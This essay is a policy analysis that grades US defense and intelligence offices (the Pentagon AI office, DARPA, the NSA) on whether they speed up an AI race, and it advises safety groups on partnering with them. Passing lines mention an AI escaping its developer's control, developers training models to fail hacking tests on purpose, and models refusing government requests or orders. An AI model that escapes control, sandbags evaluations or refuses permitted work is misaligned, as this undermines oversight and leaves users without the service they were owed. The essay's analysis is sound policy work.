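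The three tests do miss the risk raised by the capture objection, because an agency can be defensive on all of them and still rely on the companies for its methods and staff. Khan warns that a body which keeps updating its own standards is always open to influence from whoever knows the technology best. Evaluators from outside both government and industry might help, but Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, finds too few people with the right skills. Many of those people presumably work for the companies now. Public money for evaluators, random assignment of evaluators to companies and open consultation on rule changes would all make capture harder. A safety group should insist on some of these measures before it backs the proposed power, particularly since the chief executive proposing it runs one of the companies that would be regulated.

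### Objections to working with security agencies

Some critics think that safety researchers shouldn't look for partners in this part of government at all. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that AI companies and safety groups have weakened the meaning of safety engineering terms in ways that help the military adopt AI faster. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. One example they give is the "safety case", which in engineering is a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. They contend that AI developers use such terms so loosely that a system can appear to meet military standards when it doesn't.

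Khlaaf and Myers West base their comparison on the work of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis during the Cold War. Starr thought that experts in a democracy should measure a risk and let the public's representatives decide how much of it to accept. For nuclear power, he recommended an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people. AI has no agreed limit. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that technologists have set their own limits instead, and justify them by pointing to an arms race with China.

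This objection should change how researchers do joint testing. If nobody has said in advance what result would stop a deployment, a test can only be used to reassure people. Before testing begins, researchers should get the office to state in writing which result would stop the deployment and which official will act on it. An office that refuses probably wants the tests for reassurance. Researchers should also prefer a limit set by Congress or a regulator to one they invented with the office. These terms don't answer the whole objection, because Khlaaf and Myers West also doubt that general-purpose AI models are reliable enough for many military uses. Researchers who doubt that a particular system is reliable enough for a military use should not help test it for that use.

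Another worry is how people describe the danger. In the 1990s, Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and other international relations scholars developed the idea of "securitization". An official securitizes an issue by presenting it as a threat to survival, and if the audience accepts this, the government can take emergency measures that normal politics would not allow. The key question is whose survival is at stake. The political scientist Nathan Sears argued that great powers so often fail to treat dangers to all of humanity as a common security problem because their rivalry leads each government to ask first what the danger means for its own position.

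Nuclear weapons are the classic case. In 1946 the United States proposed to put dangerous nuclear work under an international authority. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to give up their bombs before controls were in place, but the Americans wanted the reverse order. The plan failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. If safety researchers persuade the government that AI is a national threat, they may get attention and money, but also a policy of developing AI before China does. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, this would count as raising enmity.

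Security agencies don't always crowd out shared solutions, though. The Pentagon paid to dismantle Soviet missiles with Russia's consent, and Amodei credits the White House with steps to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. His essay shows how easily the two ways of talking mix, since he proposes coordinating with China on safety but insists that authoritarian states must not build AI first. A researcher briefing an agency can at least describe dangers that exist whichever country has the model, such as a system escaping its developer's control. The damage from the framing may still add up across many briefings, and grading one office at a time won't detect it.

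Other people object that the tests steer safety researchers away from the offices that need them most. A race-accelerating office deploys more systems and checks them less, so one good engineer there might prevent more accidents than ten at an office that is already careful.

Nuclear history gives this argument some support. Around 1960, members of Congress toured NATO bases and found lightly guarded American nuclear weapons on allied aircraft. Sandia, one of the Atomic Energy Commission's weapons laboratories, developed locks that prevented anyone without the code from arming a weapon. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered such locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe. The commission's weapons program was race-accelerating, judged by its production capacity, so a veto would have kept safety engineers away from it. The locks reduced the risk of unauthorized use without adding warheads,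 although they probably also made it easier for Congress to leave the weapons where they were.

A safety fix also helps only if the office that receives it uses it. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, claimed that the Strategic Air Command left the codes for unlocking its Minuteman missiles set to eight zeros for years so that the locks could not delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this.

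The matching rule would have allowed work on the locks, because the weapons were already in service and the fix did not make them more powerful. The rule forbids lending staff to a race-accelerating office, which will sometimes be a mistake. An exception makes sense if the person on loan is given written authority to stop a deployment. Without it, they may mainly make the office look careful.

### When to grade again, and how to leave

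A grade describes an office only at the time it was graded. Frontier compute keeps changing, so every office needs a new grade at least once a year. Some events should prompt regrading sooner.

| Event | Test to repeat | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| A new law, executive order or strategy | Mandate | Whether the tasks or performance measures now reward fielding |
| A large shift of money between protection and fielding | Mandate | Whether the staff moved too |
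| A new chief | Mandate and China | The first speeches, deadlines and budget request |
| A new reporting line | Mandate | What the new superior has to deliver |
| A revised official estimate of China | China | Whether the office changed its plans as well |
| A big chip purchase or cloud contract | Compute | How much of the computing time goes to testing |
| A new publication policy | All three | Which earlier findings outsiders can no longer check |

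A new reporting line is easy to overlook because the office may keep its name, staff and budget. If a testing team starts reporting to the official in charge of deployment, that official can rewrite the team's goals without a new law. CAISSI changed both its chief and its name in 2026, and the new chief is a better reason to grade it again than the new name.

Publication policy deserves more attention. Taylor (2026) argues in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* that the government should check powerful AI against public safety benchmarks that people can interpret. An office that stops publishing its methods may have a good reason, since some test results would help attackers. But outsiders then have less evidence for every grade, so a partner should ask for a confidential briefing or move to a partnership that requires less commitment.

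The partner and the office should agree on how to end the partnership before the work starts, while the office still wants something. After two years, the partner's staff will have friends at the office, and perhaps salaries that depend on it. A written agreement can name the events that let either side withdraw and set a notice period of, say, 60 days. It should also settle who keeps the test questions and whether the partner may publicly announce that it has left. Even a one-line announcement stops the office from citing a partnership that has ended.

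A partner that leaves can't take back the methods it has shared, so it should hand them over in stages and check how the office used each one before providing the next. Staff with security clearances may never be able to explain in public why they left, so they need to know beforehand which inspector general or congressional committee they can lawfully tell. Leaving is a realistic option financially if the partner caps the share of its income that comes from any one office and has enough savings to cover the loss of that income for six months.

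When safety groups back a legal power, an expiry date serves as their exit term. If the power to block training lapsed after three years unless Congress renewed it, the agency would have to defend its record, and the groups could reconsider their support.

Good terms can also change whether a project is worth starting. In the invented example, if the right to withhold later results cut the chance of speeding a deployment from 5% to 3%, the expected harm would fall from 1.25 to 0.75, and the net gain would rise from 0.75 to 1.25.

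## Applying the tests to the Pentagon

The Super Intelligence Office is the unit to start with, because most outsiders who want to work with the Pentagon on AI will deal with it first. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the office its current orders in January 2026, ten months before its name changed.

### A mandate for speed

The Department of War (2026) set out those orders in a six-page strategy memorandum, which Hegseth signed on January 9. His goal is an "AI-first" military. Adding AI to existing routines won't be enough, he wrote, so staff should redesign each routine as if today's AI had existed from the start. He began with seven "Pace-Setting Projects":

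| Project | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Elite units and technology companies try out new ways of fighting with and against AI, and scale up what works |
| Agent Network | AI agents help commanders manage battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike |
| Ender's Foundry | Faster simulations, to stay ahead of enemies that use AI |
| Open Arsenal | Turning technical intelligence into weapons within hours |
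| Project Grant | Deterring enemies with shifting pressure in place of fixed deployments |
| GenAI.mil | Commercial AI models for all three million military and civilian staff, on secret networks too |
| Enterprise Agents | A method for quickly and securely building AI agents for office work |

None of the seven projects exists mainly to prevent accidents or attacks. Ender's Foundry comes closest, since a simulation can reveal a fault before soldiers encounter it in the field.

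Performance measures are the best evidence about this office because Hegseth specified them in detail. Each project had six months to demonstrate something to its users. Project leaders report monthly to the deputy secretary and to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. The AI office must measure "deployment velocity" for each project and rank the Pentagon's other AI efforts by speed and impact. Future funding depends mainly on how much people use a tool and what it does for their missions. None of these measures counts faults found or accidents avoided.

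Hegseth also wants the newest commercial models in service within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for choosing suppliers. A company that asks for another month of testing on military networks therefore risks losing the next contract. The target has some merit, because newer models are often more reliable and an organization that can update quickly can also replace a faulty model quickly. But Hegseth gave a different reason for speed. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means getting a model to do what its developers and users intend.

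The memorandum lists testing, certification and security approvals among the possible "blockers" to fielding. Michael runs a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by law. This includes safety checks that exist only in Pentagon policy, so a partner needs to know which checks Congress has put into law.

### What Congress wrote down

Three weeks before the memorandum, Congress enacted the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, the annual law that sets defense policy. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) identifies nearly two dozen AI provisions in it. Many speed up adoption, but several require the Pentagon to check what it adopts. The table also draws on the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

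| Section | Requirement | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 1061 | Tell Congress whenever the Pentagon waives its review of an autonomous weapon | 30 days after each waiver |
| 1512 | Adopt a security policy for all military AI, covering risks such as poisoned training data | No date in either summary |
| 1513 | Set security standards for AI contractors, weighing the risks against the cost of delay | Progress report by June 16, 2026 |
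| 1533 | Create a standard way to assess AI models, then assess the major systems | June 1, 2027, and January 1, 2028 |
| 1535 | Set up an AI Futures Steering Committee to plan for advanced AI, including artificial general intelligence | Report by January 31, 2027 |

Michael's board can't waive any of these provisions, but they are weaker in practice than they look. The head of the Super Intelligence Office leads the assessment team under section 1533 and must also get new models into service within 30 days. Carrigan found that agencies handle this kind of arrangement badly, where one office both supports and restrains the same target. The deadlines are also mismatched, since about seventeen 30-day periods could pass between the memorandum and the deadline for the assessment method.

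Section 1533 also defines a major system as one with at least 500 users a year in the department, but Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful systems may have only a handful. The Steering Committee has no staff or budget of its own and has to meet only once every three months. Senator Jim Banks asked Hegseth for a briefing about it in March. Congress wanted the committee in place by April 1, but at the end of June there was no public sign that it existed.

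Staffing is worse than the law would suggest. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, reviewed the Pentagon office that has overseen the responsible use of AI since 2022. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the office had filled three of its ten authorized posts, in a department with a workforce of three million.

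The Super Intelligence Office is race-accelerating on the mandate test. Its safety tasks have legal force, and its rating would rise to mixed if those tasks came with funding and with measures that affect its managers' careers. The Steering Committee's January report is the next good chance to check.

### Adversaries without names

Hegseth never mentioned China in his memorandum. He wrote that the military must "build on its lead over our adversaries" and push out updates "faster than the enemy can adapt", and he called the situation an "AI arms race". He used the comparison with adversaries as a target, so the office is race-accelerating on this test too.

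Hegseth's reference to a lead is revealing because he argues for haste while believing that the United States is ahead. In 1960, Thomas Gates argued for patience even though he believed the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in missiles. Hegseth's public text contains no estimate of what any rival can do, so no new estimate could change the plan. A classified annex may contain a better analysis, but the deadlines apply regardless of its contents.

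In the same defense act, Congress used a comparison differently, as a warning followed by a repair. Section 1532 bars the Pentagon from using AI from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with exceptions for purposes such as research. Pentagon staff carry out the ban, but it was not their office's idea, so it does little to raise the grade.

### Compute: mostly rented

The Pentagon has run its own supercomputers for decades, mainly for jobs such as weather forecasting and aircraft design, but it gets frontier models from companies and runs them largely on rented machines. Under its main cloud contract, signed in 2022, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle compete for up to $9 billion of work through 2028.

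In January the Department of War promised "substantial resources" for AI compute but gave no figures. Hegseth wants to draw on private investment, set standards for secure data centers and use the computing platform of the Energy Department's Genesis Mission. In October 2025 the Air Force offered private developers about 3,100 acres on five of its bases for AI data centers. The chips in such a center would belong to the developer, unless the lease reserved some for the military.

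If 1% of GenAI.mil's three million potential users are active at once, it has to serve 30,000 people. At the rate worked out for the compute test, that takes roughly 15,000 H100-class chips. Use on this scale counts as widely running a frontier model, even if every chip belongs to Amazon or Google.

Cost would not stop the Pentagon from training a model either. At an assumed $2 an hour, the 69 million chip-hours for a run of 10^26 operations would cost $138 million, or about one ten-thousandth of the 2027 budget request. The Pentagon would have more trouble getting engineers who know how to train a model and a block of connected chips that no company needs for itself.

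The grade is again race-accelerating, because most of the Pentagon's known use of computing is for deployment. The evidence is weaker here than on the other two tests, because contract totals don't separate AI chips from email and file storage, and the Pentagon publishes no breakdown of computing time. If officials showed that a large share of that time went to testing or protection, the grade could rise to mixed.

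Because this office got three bad grades, the matching rule allows only two kinds of partnership with it. Researchers can warn it about faults or help test systems already in service, such as the models on GenAI.mil.

### A quieter office

Better grades will also be harder to earn now that the Super Intelligence Office publishes less. Vincent found that the office's redesigned website no longer gives the names of most of its leaders or basic details of its current priorities. An anonymous source told her that the Army colonel in charge of Maven had left that post and that several other senior jobs were empty. Maven is the Pentagon's main AI software for following a battle and directing forces, and its use has grown quickly this year. The secrecy about who runs Maven is hard to reconcile with Hegseth's call for "single accountable leaders".

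This doesn't lower any of the three grades, since the January orders are still public and in force, but an outsider could miss an improvement. If the office hired 20 people next spring to test models, a partner would probably have to hear it from Congress, whose defense committees are due a briefing after each major step under section 1533. A year ago, an organization chart might have shown such hiring.

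### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On September 30, Hegseth announced a new military command for drones and robots. Vincent reported in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) that it will have "service-like authorities", meaning powers like those of the Army or Navy. Hegseth wants the command to both buy weapons and use them, so soldiers and engineers can change a design within one short cycle. Myers and Tucker reported in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) that each service will set up its own component of the command.

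A small team called Project Agincourt is preparing to set up the Pentagon's Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, obtained an internal memo of November 30 that gives the team's schedule. The team has to consult Congress about the command's powers by December 31 and propose a commander by January 7. The command is due to begin operating by October 1, 2027. The command needs a new law, but the memo's two signatories noted that Hegseth can delegate powers he already has if Congress doesn't act.

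The approved mission is to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" while "winning the cost exchange". This mandate is race-accelerating because it calls for fielding systems by a deadline. "Winning the cost exchange" means destroying an enemy's weapons for less than they cost, which is close to Jervis's question about the relative cost of attack and defense. Cheap drones have helped Ukraine defend itself, so it isn't obvious whether they favor the attacker or the defender. If they favor the attacker, a command that buys them in bulk will frighten rivals more than one that buys tanks.

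In his speech, Hegseth drew comparisons mostly with the war in Ukraine and Agincourt, and he used both to argue for adopting new weapons faster. The command is therefore race-accelerating on the comparisons test, at least provisionally. It has published nothing about compute, so under the default rule it gets the same grade on the compute test.

The command doesn't change the Super Intelligence Office's grades, but it gives the Pentagon a second large unit whose managers are accountable for speed. The command requires legislation, which gives safety researchers their best opportunity because Congress can attach conditions before the command exists.

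### The dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic shows how it responds when a supplier insists on limits. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The company's terms for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon did not object at first. It gave the company a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 its AI office awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million.

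That fall, while negotiating over GenAI.mil, officials told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. In his January strategy, Hegseth then ordered similar wording into every AI contract. At a meeting on February 24, he gave Anthropic three days to agree and said that otherwise he would label it a supply-chain risk, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. He was threatening to treat the same company as either a danger to national security or essential to it.

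Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Formal designations followed in early March.

The government argues that elected leaders and their appointees decide how the military fights, and that a supplier should have no veto. Michael wrote that a hostile company might disable or alter a model during an operation. He also said that Anthropic had wanted officials to call it in real time to ask for an exception to its limits. The government also cited a 2025 incident in which Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version.

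For Anthropic, Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human supervision, and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI can do with data about Americans. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The company also showed that it can't see, change or switch off a model once the military has it. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before approving it for operations. (Those are the tests that the 30-day target squeezes.)

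The limit on autonomous weapons matters because existing policy is looser than it sounds. A Pentagon directive requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over force. Basumallik and colleagues explain that a person can meet this requirement by assessing the situation and launching a weapon that then operates by itself. The deputy secretary can also waive the usual reviews when there is an urgent military need. "All lawful uses" would therefore cover a wide range of autonomous weapons.

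Hegseth made the two designations under different laws, which is why two courts have ruled. Anthropic (2026) wrote in its appeal brief that one rests on a defense procurement statute and the other on a separate supply-chain law.

On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the first designation, finding that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its views and denied it a fair process. The statute concerns an adversary who might sabotage a system, and government lawyers had conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. Lin also noted that Michael had emailed Amodei on March 4, just after the designation, to say the two sides were "very close". She agreed that the Pentagon may choose whichever AI supplier it likes.

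On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" that an overly constrained model might shut down and cause an operation to fail. This could happen without anyone at the company meaning harm, because a model's training alone could lead it to refuse an order. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

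The second designation still stands, but Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to the rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favored the president's side in three major cases since 2018.

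The government has a point that the public's representatives, not a company, should decide how much risk is acceptable. Chauncey Starr would also have left that decision to them. This supports a law from Congress or a change of supplier, but it does much less to justify barring contractors from unrelated business with the company.

The dispute supports grading the Pentagon's mandate as race-accelerating, since Hegseth treated two narrow limits as obstacles to remove. It also shows how quickly a grade can go out of date. In July 2025 the AI office signed an agreement with Anthropic that kept both limits, and seven months later the same limits were grounds for blacklisting the company. Anthropic says this has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. A small safety group that disagrees with the Pentagon in public might lose work with other agencies too, and no exit clause would protect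 it from that.

### DARPA and the test office

Two parts of the Pentagon deserve better grades. One is a group of programs at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which President Eisenhower's administration created in 1958 after Sputnik. DARPA exists both to protect the country from technological surprise and to surprise its rivals, so the agency as a whole is mixed. Its 2024 budget was about $4 billion.

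The Pentagon's assurance programs, which study whether AI can be trusted, lean clearly toward protection. GARD, which began in 2019, produced free tools for testing whether a model withstands deceptive inputs. AI Quantified seeks mathematical guarantees of what a model can do. In the AI Cyber Challenge, teams built systems that find and repair flaws in widely used open-source software. In August 2025, the seven finalists' systems found 54 planted flaws and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws. A newer program, SABER, attacks the military's own battlefield AI to find its weaknesses.

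These DARPA programs are defensive on the mandate test. They are mixed on comparisons, because DARPA justifies its work both by threats and by the wish to stay ahead. They are defensive on compute, because DARPA has no laboratories of its own and pays outside teams to do the research. Together, these results permit any form of partnership up to taking DARPA's money. SABER needs the most care, because a finding of no problems could become a reason to field a weapon.

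The main weakness is that DARPA's director answers to Michael, who also runs the board for removing barriers to fielding. Programs usually last only a few years, so a partner has to grade each new one separately.

The other exception is the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. Congress created it in 1983 to check whether weapons work under realistic conditions. Its director reports to both the defense secretary and Congress, and a major weapon can't go into full production until the director has reported on it. The director can't forbid production, but a bad report to Congress is hard to ignore. The office is defensive on the mandate test, because it succeeds by finding faults and isn't rewarded for early delivery. It studies enemy weapons to see whether American ones would survive them, which is the warning use. It doesn't need frontier compute.

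The office lacks people. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered it cut to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, about half its earlier size, and ended its contractor support. He argued that some of its work was redundant. Congress has since offered a little protection through Section 1507 of the 2026 act, which bars him from eliminating certain teams of friendly hackers who support operational tests unless he first gives Congress a formal certification.

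| Unit | Mandate | Comparisons | Compute | Most committing partnership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Intelligence Office | Race-accelerating | Race-accelerating | Race-accelerating | Testing systems already in use |
| Autonomous Warfare Command (planned) | Race-accelerating | Race-accelerating | Race-accelerating, by default | Sharing warnings, until it has systems in use |
| DARPA assurance programs | Defensive | Mixed | Defensive | Taking money |
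| Operational test office | Defensive | Defensive | Defensive | Backing new legal powers |

The test office is the only one of the four for which a safety group could support new powers. Its present power suits ships and aircraft, which have a clear date for full production, but not a chatbot that changes every month and never reaches such a date. Congress could use the law for the Autonomous Warfare Command to require the test office to report on any drone that picks its own targets, both before the drone enters service and after each major software change. The office has 46 people and couldn't keep up with this work, so the same law would have to fund more staff.

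## Applying the tests to the intelligence agencies

The National Security Agency (NSA) is part of the Pentagon, but its main work is intercepting and decoding foreign communications and protecting the government's most sensitive networks from foreign spies, rather than fielding weapons. Since 2010 its director has also led Cyber Command, the military command that hacks foreign networks.

Both jobs depend on finding weaknesses that a system's makers missed. Foreign ministries and American hospitals run much of the same software, so the NSA can't get a flaw repaired at the hospitals and still use it for long against the ministries. The conflict Carrigan described, between supporting and restraining the same target, can therefore arise over a single flaw.

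### Keeping or repairing a flaw

Suppose an NSA analyst discovers that a popular email server lets outsiders in without a password. If the agency tells the server's maker, the company will release a fix, and the foreign ministry whose mail the NSA wants to read will install it too. If the agency keeps quiet, it can read the mail, but every American user stays exposed to anyone else who finds the flaw.

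The government decides such cases through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which "equities" means the interests at stake. The White House published its rules in November 2017:

1. An agency that finds a flaw unknown to the public submits it, with a recommendation to disclose it or keep it.
2. Other agencies have five business days to agree or object.
3. If they can't settle the matter among themselves, a board from ten departments and agencies votes. The Commerce Department and the CIA both have seats. An agency that loses can appeal to the National Security Council.
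4. After a decision to disclose, the government tries to tell the maker within seven business days. If it keeps the flaw, the board reconsiders every year.

The NSA runs the secretariat for this process. Some flaws are exempt from the vote because of agreements with partners or sensitive operations, and the details of those exemptions are classified. The published figures are also incomplete. In 2015 the NSA announced that it had disclosed 91% of the flaws that went through its own review, but didn't say how severe they were or how long it had used them before disclosing them. For 2023 the government reported disclosing 39 flaws but didn't say how many it kept.

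Keeping a flaw is less dangerous if nobody else is likely to find it. In 2017 Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied a private collection of flaws and estimated that outsiders found about 5.7% of them each year. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris put the rate at 15% to 20% for a different sample. If the rate stays constant, a flaw's chance of remaining private for five years is easy to work out:

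| Chance each year that somebody else finds the flaw | Chance that nobody has found it after five years |
|---|---|
| 5.7% | 75% |
| 15% | 44% |
| 50% (an invented figure) | 3% |

AI models that search for flaws in bulk move the rate toward the bottom row. That strengthens the case for telling the maker about a flaw, because criminals and foreign spies will soon find it too. But it also gives an intelligence agency a reason to use the flaw immediately, while it still works.

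### EternalBlue and the merged agency

In 2013, after Edward Snowden leaked NSA secrets, President Obama asked five outside experts to review the agency's work. They recommended moving its defensive arm into a separate Pentagon agency. They also wanted the government to get previously unknown software flaws fixed, with rare and brief exceptions for the most important spying. Obama kept the NSA intact. In February 2016 its director, Admiral Michael Rogers, announced that he would instead merge the defensive staff with the people who intercept communications.

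Rogers made a serious argument that the two groups need the same skills and learn from each other. In Carrigan's formal model, one organization is also the better choice when tasks depend on each other. But after the merger, nobody below the director had protection as their only job, and in 2019 the NSA partly reversed the merger by creating a Cybersecurity Directorate.

The best-known failure of the double mission came in between and involved EternalBlue, an NSA tool that exploited a flaw in how Windows computers share files. Former officials told the *Washington Post* that the agency had used it for more than five years. After learning that somebody had stolen it, the NSA warned Microsoft, which released a fix in March 2017. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April. In May, North Korean hackers used it in WannaCry, an attack that locked more than 200,000 computers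 in about 150 countries and led British hospitals to cancel an estimated 19,000 appointments. In June, Russian military hackers used it in NotPetya, which the White House estimated did more than $10 billion of damage worldwide.

The NSA isn't to blame for all of this. Microsoft had released a patch two months before WannaCry, and NotPetya also spread by stealing passwords. Still, if the agency had told Microsoft about the flaw five years earlier, far fewer computers would have been open to attack. In January 2020, by contrast, the NSA reported a serious Windows 10 flaw to Microsoft and publicly took credit for finding it.

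Anyone who gives the NSA a dangerous finding about an AI model should therefore consider that the agency might use the finding in its own operations, and that someone might steal it from the agency.

### Executive Order 14409, step by step

President Trump's order of June 2, 2026 put the NSA in the middle of the government's testing of AI models. The relevant part, in the text published by the Federal Register, works like this:

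1. **The test.** The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks, had 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring how well AI models can hack.
2. **The threshold.** They also had to settle how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. **The decision.** The NSA's director makes "such a determination" after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, CISA and others from the Pentagon. None of them has a veto.
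4. **Early access.** A developer may ask whether a model it is still building is covered. If so, it may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
5. **Trusted partners.** The developer and the government together choose who else gets the model early, in order to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.
6. **No license.** Nothing in this part of the order authorizes the government to require a license or advance approval for a model.

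In the third step, "such a determination" follows a sentence about the threshold, but it could also cover the decision on each model. If it does, the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models have crossed it. The others only have to consult the Commerce Department, whose center was already testing models, while they design the process.

The 30 days are counted back from the release to trusted partners, so the public release may come later. Earlier drafts asked for 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Thirty days is long enough for automated tests, since by the earlier estimate 1,000 chips could finish a million long tests in about 12 days, but it is less likely to be long enough to fix the problems they find.

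The order also doesn't specify what happens if a model turns out to be dangerous. The agencies can warn the developer, but the developer can release it anyway. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists other gaps: a big developer may decline to take part, the criteria may be too narrow, and the order provides no new money. Collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems also gives hackers a reason to attack those systems, and the details could be stolen, as the NSA's EternalBlue exploit was.

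The program is voluntary, but the Congressional Research Service notes that the administration has required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced hacking abilities. A developer that knows this may not feel entirely free to decline to take part.

The most clearly defensive part of the order created a clearinghouse for software flaws, which the White House (2026) launched in July under the name Gold Eagle. It collects and checks reports of flaws, then sends the most urgent repairs to companies and agencies. Because the order gives the NSA a role in forming the clearinghouse, anyone reporting a flaw there should get a written promise that the government will pass the flaw to the software's maker and not hold it back for operations.

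A White House official told Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, that the framework for early access was ready by its August deadline and that talks on the next steps had begun. The tests measure a model's offensive abilities before its wider release. Later in August, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, would not name the companies in the talks or confirm that any of them had given the agency an unreleased model. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many models the NSA has tested or whether a test has ever changed a release.

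### Setting the standard and applying it

In October the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), by Mingyan Liu, criticized this arrangement. Liu reads the order as letting the NSA's director both set the standard and decide which models meet it, so no outsider can catch a mistake. Liu also found no public criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

Liu proposes using federally funded research centers as outside assessors. These are nonprofits, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, that do long-term work for the government and already have cleared staff and secure buildings. They don't depend on money from AI developers, so they gain nothing whichever way they judge. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision. Liu also wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what a company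 does.

There is a reasonable case for keeping the tests themselves secret. A good hacking test describes attacks that work, and a developer who had the questions could train a model to pass, or to fail on purpose. If the threshold were public, a developer could also aim to score just below it. Liu's plan mostly avoids these problems because the assessors would work under the same secrecy as the NSA.

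The plan is weaker on independence from the government. All the research centers Liu names do a lot of work for the Pentagon, and one of them, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing, is sponsored by the NSA, which makes it an odd choice to check the NSA's work. The NSA also has an interest in which models it designates, because it can ask to see those models early. Like the Air Force in the missile gap, it would produce an estimate that affects what it receives. An assessor that answers to a civilian department would be better placed to notice if the threshold gradually fell.

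The NSA could publish some figures without helping an attacker, such as how many models it tested each year, how many it designated, and how often an outside assessor reached a different result.

### Access to "all the models"

Kosiba told an audience in August that the NSA wants "access to all the models". In *Tim Kosiba*, Bennet (2026) describes several forms this could take: using a model on the company's servers, installing it in a government facility, or using it to test the security of classified networks. Kosiba linked the talks to the order's voluntary testing. But he also said AI is improving so fast that the agency has to acquire and field it more aggressively.

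An agency with early access to a model can test it, but can also use it for spying. If the NSA receives a model 30 days before anyone else, it can measure the model's hacking ability and warn the developer. It could also spend those 30 days using the model to look for flaws in foreign networks, whose defenders don't have it yet. The order allows conditions on the "use" of an early model, so a developer can try to forbid such spying in writing. A safety group invited to help with the tests should ask what those conditions are, and whether flaws found with an early model go through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process.

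The NSA's plans include fielding AI. *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency's cybersecurity chief expects AI to do tasks that now take days or weeks "much faster." Kosiba promised that humans would always "double-, triple-check" the results to make sure the agency obeys the law. This safeguard is sensible, but it becomes harder to keep as the volume of results grows.

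### The reported pause in code-breaking research

In late 2026 the NSA's two jobs came into conflict over AI and encryption. Much of the encryption on the internet relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set and very hard to solve, such as finding the factors of a huge number. A faster way of solving them could expose bank transfers and private messages, including old ones, because spies can record encrypted traffic now and decode it later. Newer "post-quantum" standards use different mathematics.

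| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Summer | Private talks begin between the administration and AI companies |
| November 30 | Anthropic announces that unreleased models found a theoretical attack on post-quantum standards, which outside experts call impractical |
| December 2 | The NSA urges everyone to upgrade sooner, citing private disclosures by AI companies |
| December 5 | OpenAI and Anthropic confirm that each found weaknesses in some current encryption, with no immediate danger |
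| December 6 | Axios reports that the administration asked the companies to pause this research |
| December 8 | The NSA denies that it is slowing AI |

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and Commerce's testing center that they were making unexpectedly fast progress. They had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration then asked them to pause, and it is unclear whether they all did. One worry was that China might steal the work.

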